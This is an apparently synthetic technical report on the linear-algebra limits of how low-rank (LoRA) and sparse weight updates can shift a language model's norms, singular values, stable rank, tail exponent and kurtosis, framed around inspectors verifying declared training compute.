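# What low-rank and sparse weight updates can and cannot change in a model's global statistics

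## The question, the weight statistics and the kinds of update

A trained language model is a file of numbers, most of which are weights arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Developers set the weights in a long pretraining stage on general text, then adjust them in shorter stages that adapt the model to instructions, tasks or subjects. Anyone who has the file can compute global statistics, which summarize a whole matrix, such as its norm or its singular values. These statistics change during pretraining, so they may indicate how much pretraining took place. How far a short later stage can change them is partly a question of linear algebra and partly one of measurement.

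Suppose an inspector has a finished model with 7 billion weights. The developer declares 400 billion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a brief fine-tune afterwards. The inspector measures the weight matrices and finds norms and spectra more typical of a model trained on ten times as much text. The developer replies that the fine-tune caused this. In a second case, the statistics match the declaration, but the inspector wonders whether a final update that took little compute produced the match. In both cases, the inspector needs to know the largest change that such an update can make to each statistic. If the discrepancy in the first case is larger than that, the fine-tune does not explain it.

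Rules on AI training may come to depend on evidence of this kind. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described a system in which a Verifier, such as a government, checks whether a Prover, the developer, followed agreed rules on large training runs. Shavit assumes that the Prover breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Total training compute is the first property to check, because it has been an indicator of what models can do. Shavit's evidence comes from the hardware and the developer's records. Chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer must produce a training transcript that accounts for the snapshots.

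*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops tests for such transcripts. A Verifier can retrain selected segments, or test whether each saved checkpoint shows an unusually good fit to the data it had supposedly just been trained on. The tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. Choi and colleagues present them as heuristics, without a proof of robustness. An inspector who has only the final weights, without logs or checkpoints, has much less evidence to work with.

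That position is common. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stated origin of fine-tuned models rests on self-reports that nobody can verify. Weights do reveal something about training. *WARP* (2026) recovers the proportions of different kinds of text in a training mixture, with a mean absolute error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, two older language models. These proportions don't show how much text was used, however, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) concludes that nobody knows exactly how much information about training data open weights contain.

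### The statistics, on a small matrix

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) into (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular, and the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ finds them. The columns of V are the input directions and the columns of U are the output directions, together called the singular vectors. The diagonal of Σ holds the stretching factors, called the singular values, which here are 6.71 and 2.24. Listed from largest to smallest, they form the spectrum. The bulk of the spectrum is everything except the few largest values, and the rank is the number of values above zero, here two.

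The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 6.71. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. The squared singular values, 45 and 5, also sum to 50. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, 50/45 ≈ 1.11. It roughly counts the directions that are as strong as the strongest one, and would be 2 if both singular values were equal.

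The entries of W have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.87. In a language model's weight matrices, the mean is usually close to zero, so the Frobenius norm is approximately the standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries. For a matrix of a given size, the two statistics therefore give nearly the same information.

The heavy-tail exponent α describes how slowly the large end of a spectrum thins out. Let λ stand for a squared singular value. Above some cutoff, the fit assumes that the density of values is proportional to λ^(−α). With α = 2, doubling the threshold halves the number of values above it; with α = 4 only an eighth remain. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which the open-source tool WeightWatcher implements. For n values above the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood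 estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

and the software picks the cutoff λ_min at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. For the small matrix, with λ equal to 45 and 5 and the cutoff at 5, this gives 1 + 2/ln 9 ≈ 1.91. Two points are of course far too few for a fit. Neither α nor the stable rank changes if every weight doubles, whereas both norms double.

An outlier feature is an internal value, computed while the model processes text, that is far larger than the rest and recurs in the same dimensions or at the same tokens. It is not a property of any single weight matrix, but a handful of weights can cause it.

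### How the statistics move with training length

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so for a model of known size, a statistic that closely tracked the number of training tokens could also be used to estimate compute. No established method estimates the amount of pretraining from any of the statistics above. The existing evidence comes from checkpoint studies, and their results differ from one statistic to the next.

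The norms are a poor guide to training length, because one value can fit two very different lengths. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion weights on 20 to 400 billion tokens, using the design of the open OLMo 2 family. They also included a public checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. Both the Frobenius and the spectral norm peaked at around 100 billion tokens.

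Weight decay could explain this. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and adds an update of roughly constant size, and eventually the two balance. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives the balance point for a vector of C weights as √(ηC/2λ), where η is the learning rate and λ, in this formula only, is the weight decay. The formula does not include training length. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) proves a similar theorem for training with constant settings.

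Borodin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, for which the formula gives a typical weight of about 0.045. At their final learning rate, a tenth of the peak, it gives 0.014. The same derivation implies that the influence of the starting norm fades over about 12,500 steps at the peak rate, or about 26 billion tokens at their batch size. This idealised estimate suggests that by a few hundred billion tokens the norm depends more on the settings than on the length of the run.

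Even an inspector who knew the learning rate and weight decay could still be wrong about the expected norm by a factor of several. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks the typical size of the weight entries and finds that it peaks, then falls to a floor proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. The constant of proportionality was about 1.51 in one run with strong weight decay and about 0.22 for Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints.

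The shape of the spectrum settles early in training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, divided each spectrum by its sum and compared it with its final form in four models of up to 2 billion weights. In GPT-2 Small, the change per step had dropped from a peak of about 0.01 to about 0.0001 soon after step 1,000, while the weights kept changing. This suggests that the shape can distinguish a barely trained model from a trained one, but is of little use for telling how long a trained model has been trained.

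However, their comparison measure, cosine similarity, can miss slow changes among the few largest values, because a completely flat spectrum and that of a square random matrix already score 0.85 out of 1. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows such changes, with the top singular values growing disproportionately during training. Borodin and colleagues also saw outlying values and narrow peaks appear in attention matrices from 100 billion tokens onwards.

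The clearest figures for stable rank come from a much smaller network, a three-layer image classifier that Martin and Mahoney (2018) trained for up to 100 passes over its data in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. In one layer, the stable rank fell by about half because the squared spectral norm roughly doubled while the Frobenius norm hardly changed. The fall therefore came almost entirely from a few singular values leaving the bulk. There is no comparable calibration of stable rank against compute for large language models.

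The exponent α has the most theory behind it. Martin and Mahoney argued that training shifts spectra from random-like towards heavy-tailed, and *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports α between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of nearly 10,000 layer matrices. According to the summary of the theory in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), α starts above 6 when a tail first forms and falls steadily as training continues, with 2 as the ideal. A statistic that fell steadily during training would meet the inspector's needs.

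Borodin and colleagues, however, found that a power-law tail had formed by 20 billion tokens and that the fit worsened with further training. The later spectra of attention matrices depart so far from a power law that a single exponent describes them badly. Other choices, such as batch size (the number of examples per step), also change α. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of another small image classifier, a miniature version of AlexNet, changed from random-like to heavy-tailed.

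*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) shows that architecture also affects α. Two models of 64 million weights, each trained on 1 million tokens, had average α values of 5.37 and 3.14. The only difference was that one used a bounding function in place of the usual normalisation layers. In another pair, trained on 118 million tokens, the bounded model had 92.2% of its layers in the power-law range, compared with 63.6% for the normalised model, but its loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher. A low α is therefore weak evidence of long training unless the models being compared share an architecture and a training recipe.

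The extreme entries seem to be the most informative of the individual entries. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tracked kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which rises with the number of extreme entries. Kurtosis rose almost without interruption during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning. It can only order models that descend from one another, and unrelated models can have very different values. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) reports a consistent result, that in some components the distribution of most entries stays close to its starting shape while isolated weights move far from the rest. There is no accepted curve for outlier features against compute.

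The best quantitative result is for fine-tuning. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned over 2,000 copies of an image generator on sets of known size and predicted the number of images from the singular values of the update. For sets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images. Smaller sets produced updates with larger norms, which the team attributes to faster overfitting. But they had access to the update separately from the base weights, and they trained their predictor on other models made with a matching recipe. They leave estimating the size of a pretraining dataset to later work.

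### The kinds of update

A weight update ΔW is a weight matrix after a stage of training minus the same matrix before it. The developer defines the stage by choosing which parameters to train and what training signal to use.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and ΔW can have any rank up to the full size of the matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and trains two thin matrices instead:

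W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

For a W with d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is a small number chosen by the developer. The rank of the update cannot exceed r. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. The α in this formula is a scaling constant, unrelated to the heavy-tail exponent. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies that recommend setting α to 2r.

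A developer can add the product to W before release, and the inspector then receives an ordinary matrix with no separate adapter. A low-rank update can change every entry of a matrix. For example, if B is the column (1, 2), A is the row (1, 1) and the scaling factor is 1, the update has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). This update has rank one and changes all four entries of the small matrix above. A sparse update leaves most stored weights exactly unchanged, but it can still have full rank.

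Updates also differ in their training signal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs written by people or other models. In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When an automatic check does the scoring, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Continued pretraining further trains the model to predict text, usually from a narrower field. Each of these methods can use full fine-tuning or LoRA.

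Rounding weights for storage can also erase small updates. Many developers release weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, which give two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight of that size either changes by at least 0.6% or keeps its old value.

### The reference matrix

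To make the bounds easier to judge, this report applies them to a 4096 by 4096 reference matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The dimensions match the width of OLMo 2 7B, and the entry size is realistic, since *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* gives a fitted scale of about 0.022 for Pythia at the end of training.

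The Frobenius norm is 0.02 × 4096 ≈ 81.9. For the largest singular value, random-matrix theory supplies the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectrum of a large matrix with independent entries. In the form that Martin and Mahoney give, the squared singular values of a square matrix, divided by the number of rows N, end at four times the variance of the entries. The largest singular value is therefore

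2 × 0.02 × √4096 = 2.56.

For a matrix this large, random variation shifts the upper edge of the spectrum by only a fraction of a percent. Half of the singular values are below about 1.03. The stable rank is (81.92/2.56)² = 1024, a quarter of the full rank. The exponent α isn't useful here because the spectrum ends at a sharp edge and has no tail to fit.

Trained matrices have heavier tails than the random law. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) examines Pythia checkpoints and finds that a value matrix (one of the attention matrices) from a late layer develops large outlying singular values towards the end of training. Query matrices also have these outliers, while attention-output matrices stay closer to the random law.

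Suppose a trained matrix has the same Frobenius norm as the reference matrix but a largest singular value of 25.6, ten times the reference figure. Its stable rank is then about 10 instead of 1024. An update with spectral norm 1 is 39% of the largest singular value in the reference matrix but 3.9% in the trained one, so calculations based on the reference matrix overestimate the update's relative size there. They underestimate its size relative to a typical singular value, because a heavy tail takes up part of the fixed Frobenius norm and leaves the other singular values smaller.

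## How far a low-rank update can move singular values and norms

Training can make the product BA in a LoRA update arbitrarily large, but the rank of the product cannot exceed r. For some global statistics, the rank alone limits the change, regardless of how long the fine-tune ran or how high its learning rate was. For others, an inspector also needs to know the size of the update to bound the change. Here W is the old matrix, W′ = W + ΔW is the new one, and σᵢ and σ′ᵢ are their i-th largest singular values. The number of singular values, n, is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

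### Interlacing

A rank-r update can move the singular values by at most r places in the sorted list:

σᵢ₊ᵣ ≤ σ′ᵢ ≤ σᵢ₋ᵣ.

After an update of rank r, the new i-th largest singular value lies between the old (i + r)-th and the old (i − r)-th. After a rank-one update, for example, the new third value lies between the old fourth and the old second. If i − r is zero or less, the rule gives no upper limit, and if i + r is greater than n, the number of singular values, the lower limit is zero. Barbarino and Noferini (2020), in *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials*, give this result for square matrices. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, use it for rectangular ones.

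The proof goes back to Hermann Weyl, who published it in 1912 for integral equations. Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, rewrites it for matrices, starting from the lemma that if B has rank k, the spectral norm of A − B is at least σₖ₊₁(A). The k + 1 strongest input directions of A span a space of dimension k + 1, and A stretches every unit vector in that space by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁(A). Since B has only rank k, it sends some unit vector v in that space to zero. A − B then has the same output on v as A does, so its spectral norm is at least σₖ₊₁(A).

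Now split W into its i − 1 strongest directions and a remainder, whose spectral norm is σᵢ(W). Split ΔW into its j − 1 strongest directions and a remainder with spectral norm σⱼ(ΔW). The two strong parts together have rank at most i + j − 2. Subtracting them from W′ leaves the sum of the remainders, with a spectral norm of at most σᵢ(W) + σⱼ(ΔW). By the lemma, that norm is also at least σᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁(W′). Therefore

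σᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁(W′) ≤ σᵢ(W) + σⱼ(ΔW).

An update ΔW of rank r has σᵣ₊₁(ΔW) = 0. Setting j = r + 1 therefore gives σ′ᵢ₊ᵣ ≤ σᵢ, which is the upper half of the interlacing result. Swapping W and W′ gives the lower half, because W is also W′ plus a matrix of rank r.

The small matrix from the previous section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. Adding the rank-one update with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (6, 7), whose singular values are 9.85 and 2.23. Interlacing requires only that the new larger value be at least 2.24 and the new smaller value at most 6.71. This restriction is weak when there are only two singular values, but it becomes strong when there are thousands, because neighbouring values then lie close together.

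### The share of singular values below a threshold

If N of the old singular values exceed some threshold, then by interlacing, between N − r and N + r of the new ones do. The share of singular values below any threshold therefore changes by at most r/n. *Asymptotic Freeness for Rectangular Random Matrices and Large Deviations* (2015) lists this as the rank inequality for covariance matrices. It uses squared singular values, but squaring preserves their order, so the bound is the same.

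On the reference matrix, a rank-16 update can move the share by at most 16/4096, or 0.39 percentage points, and a rank-256 update by at most 6.25 points. Ranks can add up when a developer merges several adapters in succession, so ten rank-16 adapters could produce a rank-160 update, with a limit of 3.9 points.

The same inequality gives a minimum rank for an observed change. If the share of singular values below some threshold changed by 10 percentage points, the update had a rank of at least 410. An inspector without the old matrix must estimate the old share from the declared training, and any error in that estimate carries over to the minimum rank.

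The median singular value is limited in the same way. After a rank-16 update, it must lie between the old singular values 16 places above and below it. On the reference matrix, the old median is about 1.034, and the new one must lie between about 1.026 and 1.043, a change of less than 1%. For a rank-256 update, the range is 0.90 to 1.17. These ranges would be wider for a matrix whose singular values are more spread out around the median.

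Some averages have a similar limit. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, a rank-r update changes its average over the n singular values by at most r/n. *An Exposition on Wigner's Semicircular Law* (2019) derives this bound for the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices, and the argument carries over to singular values. For example, capping the reference matrix's singular values at 2.56 gives a mean of about 1.09, and a rank-16 update can move this mean by at most 0.01. Without the cap, one very large singular value could move the mean by any amount.

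### Limits from the size of the update

Setting j = 1 in Weyl's inequality gives a limit that has nothing to do with rank. No singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the update:

|σ′ᵢ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖ΔW‖.

*Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) presents this as Weyl's bound and credits Leon Mirsky with a more general one. Mirsky's bound covers all the shifts together. In the form needed here, the root of their summed squares is at most the Frobenius norm of the update:

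√Σ(σ′ᵢ − σᵢ)² ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F.

This follows from squaring and expanding both sides. Each side becomes the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of W and W′, minus twice a cross term. The cross term is Σσᵢσ′ᵢ on the left and the sum of the products of matching entries of W and W′ on the right. Von Neumann's trace inequality shows that the right cross term is never larger than the left one, so the left side is never larger than the right.

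The small matrix comes close to both limits. Its update has only one nonzero singular value, so the update's spectral and Frobenius norms are both √10 ≈ 3.16. The matrix's larger singular value moved by 3.14 and its smaller one by 0.002.

A rank-16 update to the reference matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 4 if the update's nonzero singular values all equal 1. By Weyl's bound, each singular value of the matrix then moves by at most 1. By Mirsky's bound, the root-mean-square shift over all 4096 values is at most 4/64 ≈ 0.06, and at most 64 values can move by 0.5 or more. Interlacing is far stricter for the median, allowing a shift of only about 0.009. It sets no upper limit on the largest singular value, so only the Weyl and Mirsky bounds limit its increase. Mirsky's bound also gives a minimum size for an update that would produce a given spectrum, as discussed in a later section.

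Released weights rarely contain an exactly low-rank update, because storing W + ΔW in BF16 rounds every entry. On the reference matrix, the typical rounding error is about 0.00003. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, they form a full-rank matrix with a spectral norm of about 0.004. Applying Weyl's bound to the rounding and interlacing to the adapter shows that each singular value can move by up to 16 places in the ordering, plus about 0.004 in value. The rounding adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the 0.39-point limit on the share.

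The general inequality, with j between 1 and r + 1, also applies to a full fine-tune whose update has a few strong directions and a weak remainder. If all but 16 of the update's singular values are below 0.01, each singular value of the fine-tuned matrix is at most 0.01 above the original value 16 places earlier in the ranking, and at most 0.01 below the original value 16 places later. To use this bound, the inspector needs evidence that the remainder is small, and a developer's statement that the fine-tune was short does not provide it.

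Neither size bound limits how far the singular vectors can turn. *FRoD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fine-tuning method that adds a sparse trainable matrix to a factorised weight matrix. It uses Weyl's bound to argue that such an update leaves the dominant singular directions essentially intact, but the bound covers only the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 0.999) has singular vectors along the two axes. Adding the matrix with rows (−0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.001), whose spectral norm is 0.0014, gives rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1). The singular values are still 1.001 and 0.999, but the singular vectors have turned by 45 degrees. Directions are stable only where the gap to the neighbouring singular values is large compared with the update.

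### What low rank leaves open

A rank-r update can raise the largest r singular values without limit by adding large multiples of the matching singular directions, each of which uses one rank. It can lower them only by a limited amount. By interlacing, the new largest singular value is at least the old σᵣ₊₁, so a rank-16 update to the reference matrix can lower the largest value from 2.56 to no less than about 2.50.

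The Frobenius norm is similarly lopsided. It can rise without limit, since one large direction is enough. For the fall, interlacing gives σ′ᵢ ≥ σᵢ₊ᵣ for every i, and summing the squares gives

‖W′‖_F² ≥ σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + … + σₙ².

A rank-r update can remove at most the energy (the summed squares) of the top r singular values, and it reaches this limit when it cancels exactly those r directions. This is the approximation theorem usually named after Eckart and Young, who published it in 1936. Stewart calls the name incorrect because Erhard Schmidt had proved the theorem in 1907.

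On the reference matrix, the top 16 singular values hold about 1.5% of the energy, so a rank-16 update can lower the Frobenius norm only from 81.9 to 81.3. The top 256 hold about 21%, and removing them would lower the norm to 72.8. An update of the same rank can lower the norm of a trained matrix by more. In the earlier example with the same Frobenius norm but a largest singular value of 25.6, that value holds almost 10% of the energy, and a rank-one update that removes it lowers the norm to 77.8.

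A low-rank update can push the stable rank in either direction. Adding one very strong direction brings it down towards 1, the lowest possible value. Weakening a dominant direction raises it. Suppose the trained matrix above has a stable rank of about 10 and its second-largest singular value is 5. A rank-one update that lowers the top value from 25.6 to 5 raises the stable rank to about 243, although only one of 4096 singular values has changed. The room for a rise depends on how far the top values stand out. Interlacing gives a ceiling of

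2r + (σᵣ₊₁² + … + σₙ²)/σᵣ₊₁²,

which for rank 16 on the reference matrix is about 1,090, only some 6% above the original 1024.

Raising one of these statistics usually changes another. Suppose a developer attributes a Frobenius norm 10% above expectation to a LoRA fine-tune. The squared norm of the reference matrix would have to grow by 21%. A rank-one update in a random direction would need a strength of about 37.5, which would put the largest singular value near 37.6 and the stable rank below 6. Spreading the increase equally over 16 directions would still give a largest singular value near 9.6 and a stable rank of about 89. In either case, the median singular value would move by less than 1%. A rank-16 update is therefore consistent with the excess norm alone, but not with an excess norm combined with a normal largest singular value and a shifted median.

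Low rank doesn't limit how extreme an update can make individual entries either, because changing a single entry is a rank-one update. If the entries of the reference matrix are normally distributed, their kurtosis is 3. Setting one of its 16.8 million entries to 2, a hundred times the standard deviation, raises the kurtosis to about 9 but changes the Frobenius norm by less than 0.1%. An inspector who used kurtosis as a sign of training length would therefore need to check how many entries produced it.

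### The tail exponent

A rank-r update can shift the exponent α more easily than the median. The fit for α uses only the upper part of the spectrum, so r singular values are a larger share of the data, and each of the top values can grow without limit.

Take a matrix with 400 squared singular values above the cutoff and a fitted exponent of 3. In the maximum-likelihood formula for α, which *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) derives for power laws in general, an exponent of 3 means that the logarithms ln(λᵢ/λ_min) sum to 200. Now let a rank-16 update multiply 16 of the 400 values by ten, which raises the corresponding singular values by a factor of 3.16. The sum grows by 16 × ln 10 ≈ 36.8, whichever 16 values the update raises, and

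α = 1 + 400/236.8 ≈ 2.69.

The original fit has a standard error of (α − 1)/√400 = 0.1, so the shift is about three standard errors. Yet the update changed only 0.39% of the singular values of a 4096-wide matrix, and the median could hardly have changed.

Lowering the exponent further requires much larger changes because the formula takes logarithms. Multiplying the 16 values by 100 gives an exponent of 2.46, but reaching 2 would require multiplying each of them by about 270,000. If the tail follows an ideal power law, pushing the 16 largest values down to the cutoff raises the exponent to about 3.4. A rank-16 update can therefore shift α by a few tenths, but a shift from 3 to 2 would leave enormous singular values. A rank-256 update could change well over half of the 400 values, so its rank would do little to limit the change in the exponent.

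The example keeps the cutoff fixed, but software such as WeightWatcher refits it after the update. A small change in the spectrum can make the cutoff jump, and that jump alone can change α. This would matter little if the tail followed a power law, because the estimate would then depend only weakly on the range of values in the fit (*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, 2022). That paper found no evidence that the spectra of trained networks generally have such tails, and it treats the exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra.

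*AlphaQ* (2026), a method for deciding how many bits to give each part of a compressed model, avoids the moving cutoff by taking a fixed number of the largest values. But it also cuts each matrix into submatrices of a standard shape and pools their spectra, and a rank-16 update can have rank 16 in every submatrix. If a 4096 by 4096 matrix is cut into four 2048 by 2048 blocks, the limit on how much the update can change the share of singular values below a threshold doubles, from 0.39 to 0.78 percentage points. An inspector therefore has to apply the bound to the matrices that the software decomposes.

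### When an added direction shows above the bulk

Weyl's bound limits how far an added direction can move the largest singular value. If the direction is unrelated to the matrix, the actual effect is smaller, and below a certain strength it disappears. Specialists call the change at this strength the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the mathematicians who first described it for a related problem.

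Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive the threshold for a large random matrix with almost any bulk. For a square matrix and a rank-one update of strength s, the new outlying singular value z solves

average over i of z/(z² − σᵢ²) = 1/s.

The left side is largest when z is at the upper edge of the bulk and falls as z moves away from it. If s is small, 1/s exceeds that largest value and the equation has no solution. The top singular value then stays at the edge of the bulk in the limit of a large matrix.

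For the reference matrix, the left side equals 1/1.28 at the edge of 2.56, so the strength must exceed 1.28. Above the threshold, the new singular value is

z = s + 1.28²/s.

For s = 2 this is 2 + 0.82 = 2.82. The corresponding singular vector aligns only partly with the added direction, and the squared cosine of the angle between them is 1 − 1.28²/s².

| Strength of the added direction | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the added direction |
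|---|---|---|
| 1.28 or less | 2.56 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.59 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10.16 | 0.98 |

For a strength of 10, Weyl's bound allows a new largest value of up to 12.56, well above the formula's 10.16. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* proves sharper bounds than Weyl's for such sums of a random matrix and a matrix whose rank is much smaller than its size.

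A rank-one update at the threshold strength of 1.28, spread evenly over the reference matrix, changes each entry by only about 0.0003, or one sixty-fourth of the standard deviation. A slightly stronger update would therefore be easier to find in the spectrum than in a histogram of the entries. *Intruder Dimensions* (Khodabandeh and Heidari Advary, 2025), a student project, uses the transition at this threshold to explain intruder dimensions, the high-ranking new singular vectors that LoRA can produce.

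The figure of 1.28 applies only to this bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold is above zero only if the density of singular values falls to zero at the edge. A random orthogonal matrix is the opposite extreme, because its singular values all equal 1. Adding a direction of any strength pushes some of them away from 1, and a strength of 0.1 already moves the largest to 1.05 and the smallest to 0.95.

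The theorem also assumes that the added direction is independent of the matrix, but a fine-tuning update depends on the model's existing weights because training computes it from them. If the update lies along the strongest singular direction of the reference matrix, its strength adds to the largest singular value, so an update of strength 0.5 moves that value from 2.56 to 3.06. An update well below the threshold can therefore be visible, and the absence of a new outlier rules out only a strong update or a weaker one aligned with the top directions. The theorem also holds the rank fixed while the matrix grows, which is a better approximation for rank 16 than for rank 256.

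A direction added to a trained matrix may show up as an outlying singular value, but pretraining also produces outliers. Someone with only the final weights therefore can't tell from the singular value alone which stage of training produced it. A value of 2.82 would not even stand out in a matrix whose largest singular value is 25.6.

### Limits by statistic

The table sorts the statistics by the kind of limit that applies. A statistic has separate rows for increases and decreases if their limits differ. The last column is for a rank-16 update to the reference matrix, except for the tail exponent, which uses the example with 400 tail values.

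| Statistic | Kind of limit | Limit | Effect of a rank-16 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of singular values below a threshold | Bounded by rank | r/n | At most 0.39 percentage points |
| Median singular value | Bounded by rank | r places in the old spectrum | Stays between 1.026 and 1.043 |
| Largest singular value, fall | Bounded by rank | Not below the old σᵣ₊₁ | From 2.56 to 2.50 at most |
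| Frobenius norm, fall | Bounded by rank | Energy of the top r values | From 81.9 to 81.3 at most |
| Stable rank, rise | Bounded by rank | 2r + (σᵣ₊₁² + … + σₙ²)/σᵣ₊₁² | From 1024 to about 1,090 at most |
| Largest singular value, rise | Bounded only by size | Spectral norm of the update | Any rise; 2.82 for one random direction of strength 2 |
| Frobenius norm, rise | Bounded only by size | Frobenius norm of the update | Any rise |
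| Stable rank, fall | Bounded only by size | Depends on the rise in the largest singular value | Any fall, down towards 1 |
| Kurtosis of the entries, rise | Bounded only by size | Depends on the largest changed entries | From 3 to 9 with one entry set to 2 |
| Tail exponent α, with a refitted cutoff | Unbounded | No general limit from rank or size | From 3 to 2.69 if the cutoff stays fixed and 16 values rise tenfold |
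| Directions of singular vectors | Unbounded | No limit without a gap between singular values | Large rotations possible where values lie close together |

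## What sparsity and low intrinsic dimension do and do not limit

A fine-tune that changes few weights or trains few parameters need not produce a low-rank update, so the interlacing limits of the previous section do not automatically apply. Changing few weights does limit how much the distribution of the entries can change and, if the changes are also small, how much the singular values can change. Training few parameters does not by itself limit any of the global statistics.

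### Few changes, full rank

An update that adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the reference matrix changes 4096 of its 16.8 million entries, or 0.024%. The update is 0.001 times the identity matrix, so all 4096 of its singular values equal 0.001 and it has full rank. Interlacing therefore places no limit on how the spectrum changes. Only Weyl's bound still limits the change, to at most 0.001 for each singular value.

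Randomly placed changes also reach full rank quickly. In *Hitting time theorems for random matrices*, Addario-Berry and Eslava (2013) start with an n by n matrix of zeros and change randomly chosen entries to ones, one at a time. A matrix with an empty row or column cannot have full rank. They prove that, for large n, the matrix almost always reaches full rank at the moment the last empty row or column gets its first nonzero entry. If a share p of the entries has changed, about n·e^(−np) rows are still empty on average. This average falls to one after n ln n changes, which for the reference matrix is about 34,000 entries, or 0.2%. After twice as many changes, the chance that any row or column is still empty is about 1 in 2,000. *Sharp transition of the invertibility of the adjacency matrices* (2018) likewise finds an abrupt transition to full rank at about ln n changes per row and identifies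 empty rows and columns as the main reason a matrix falls short of full rank.

The rank is nearly full well before that point. Addario-Berry and Eslava show that once the number of changes exceeds half of n ln n, the rank is usually n minus the number of empty rows or of empty columns, whichever is larger. With 20,000 random changes, an update to the reference matrix would have about 31 empty rows, about as many empty columns, and a rank of about 4,065. The theorem assumes that every change equals 1. Real changes differ in size, but for a given pattern of changed entries, almost every choice of sizes gives a rank at least as high as setting them all to 1.

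Some fine-tuning methods deliberately use sparse, high-rank updates. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) trains only 1–2% of a model's weights and reports better results than LoRA on several language and vision tasks. However, the rank of a sparse update depends on where the changes are, because it cannot exceed the number of rows or columns that contain a change. If the changed 1% of the reference matrix all lay in 41 rows, the update would have a rank of at most 41.

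*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the singular values of sparse and dense random noise. The two spectra were almost indistinguishable, and both declined slowly, with no dominant values. Random-matrix theory predicts this. If the entries are independent and each row keeps many nonzero ones, setting most entries to zero lowers their variance, which rescales the spectrum but hardly changes its shape.

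In the same comparison, a selected part of a model's pretrained weights, with all other entries set to zero, had a spectrum as heavy-tailed as that of the full matrix. So did a real update from full fine-tuning with RLVR. A few directions may therefore hold most of the energy of a real sparse update, but this comes from the update's structure, not its sparsity, so an inspector would have to establish it separately.

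### What sparsity limits

If an update changes a fraction f of the entries, the share of entries below any threshold changes by at most f. This limit corresponds to the r/n limit for singular values. For the diagonal update, that share can change by at most 0.024 percentage points, however large the changes to the entries are.

An update that changes 20% of the entries can move the share by at most 20 points, but this limit is of little use unless the inspector also knows how large the changes are. If no change exceeds 0.0001, only entries within 0.0001 of the threshold can cross it. If the entries of the reference matrix are normally distributed, at most 0.2% of them lie that close on either side, so the share moves by at most 0.2 points.

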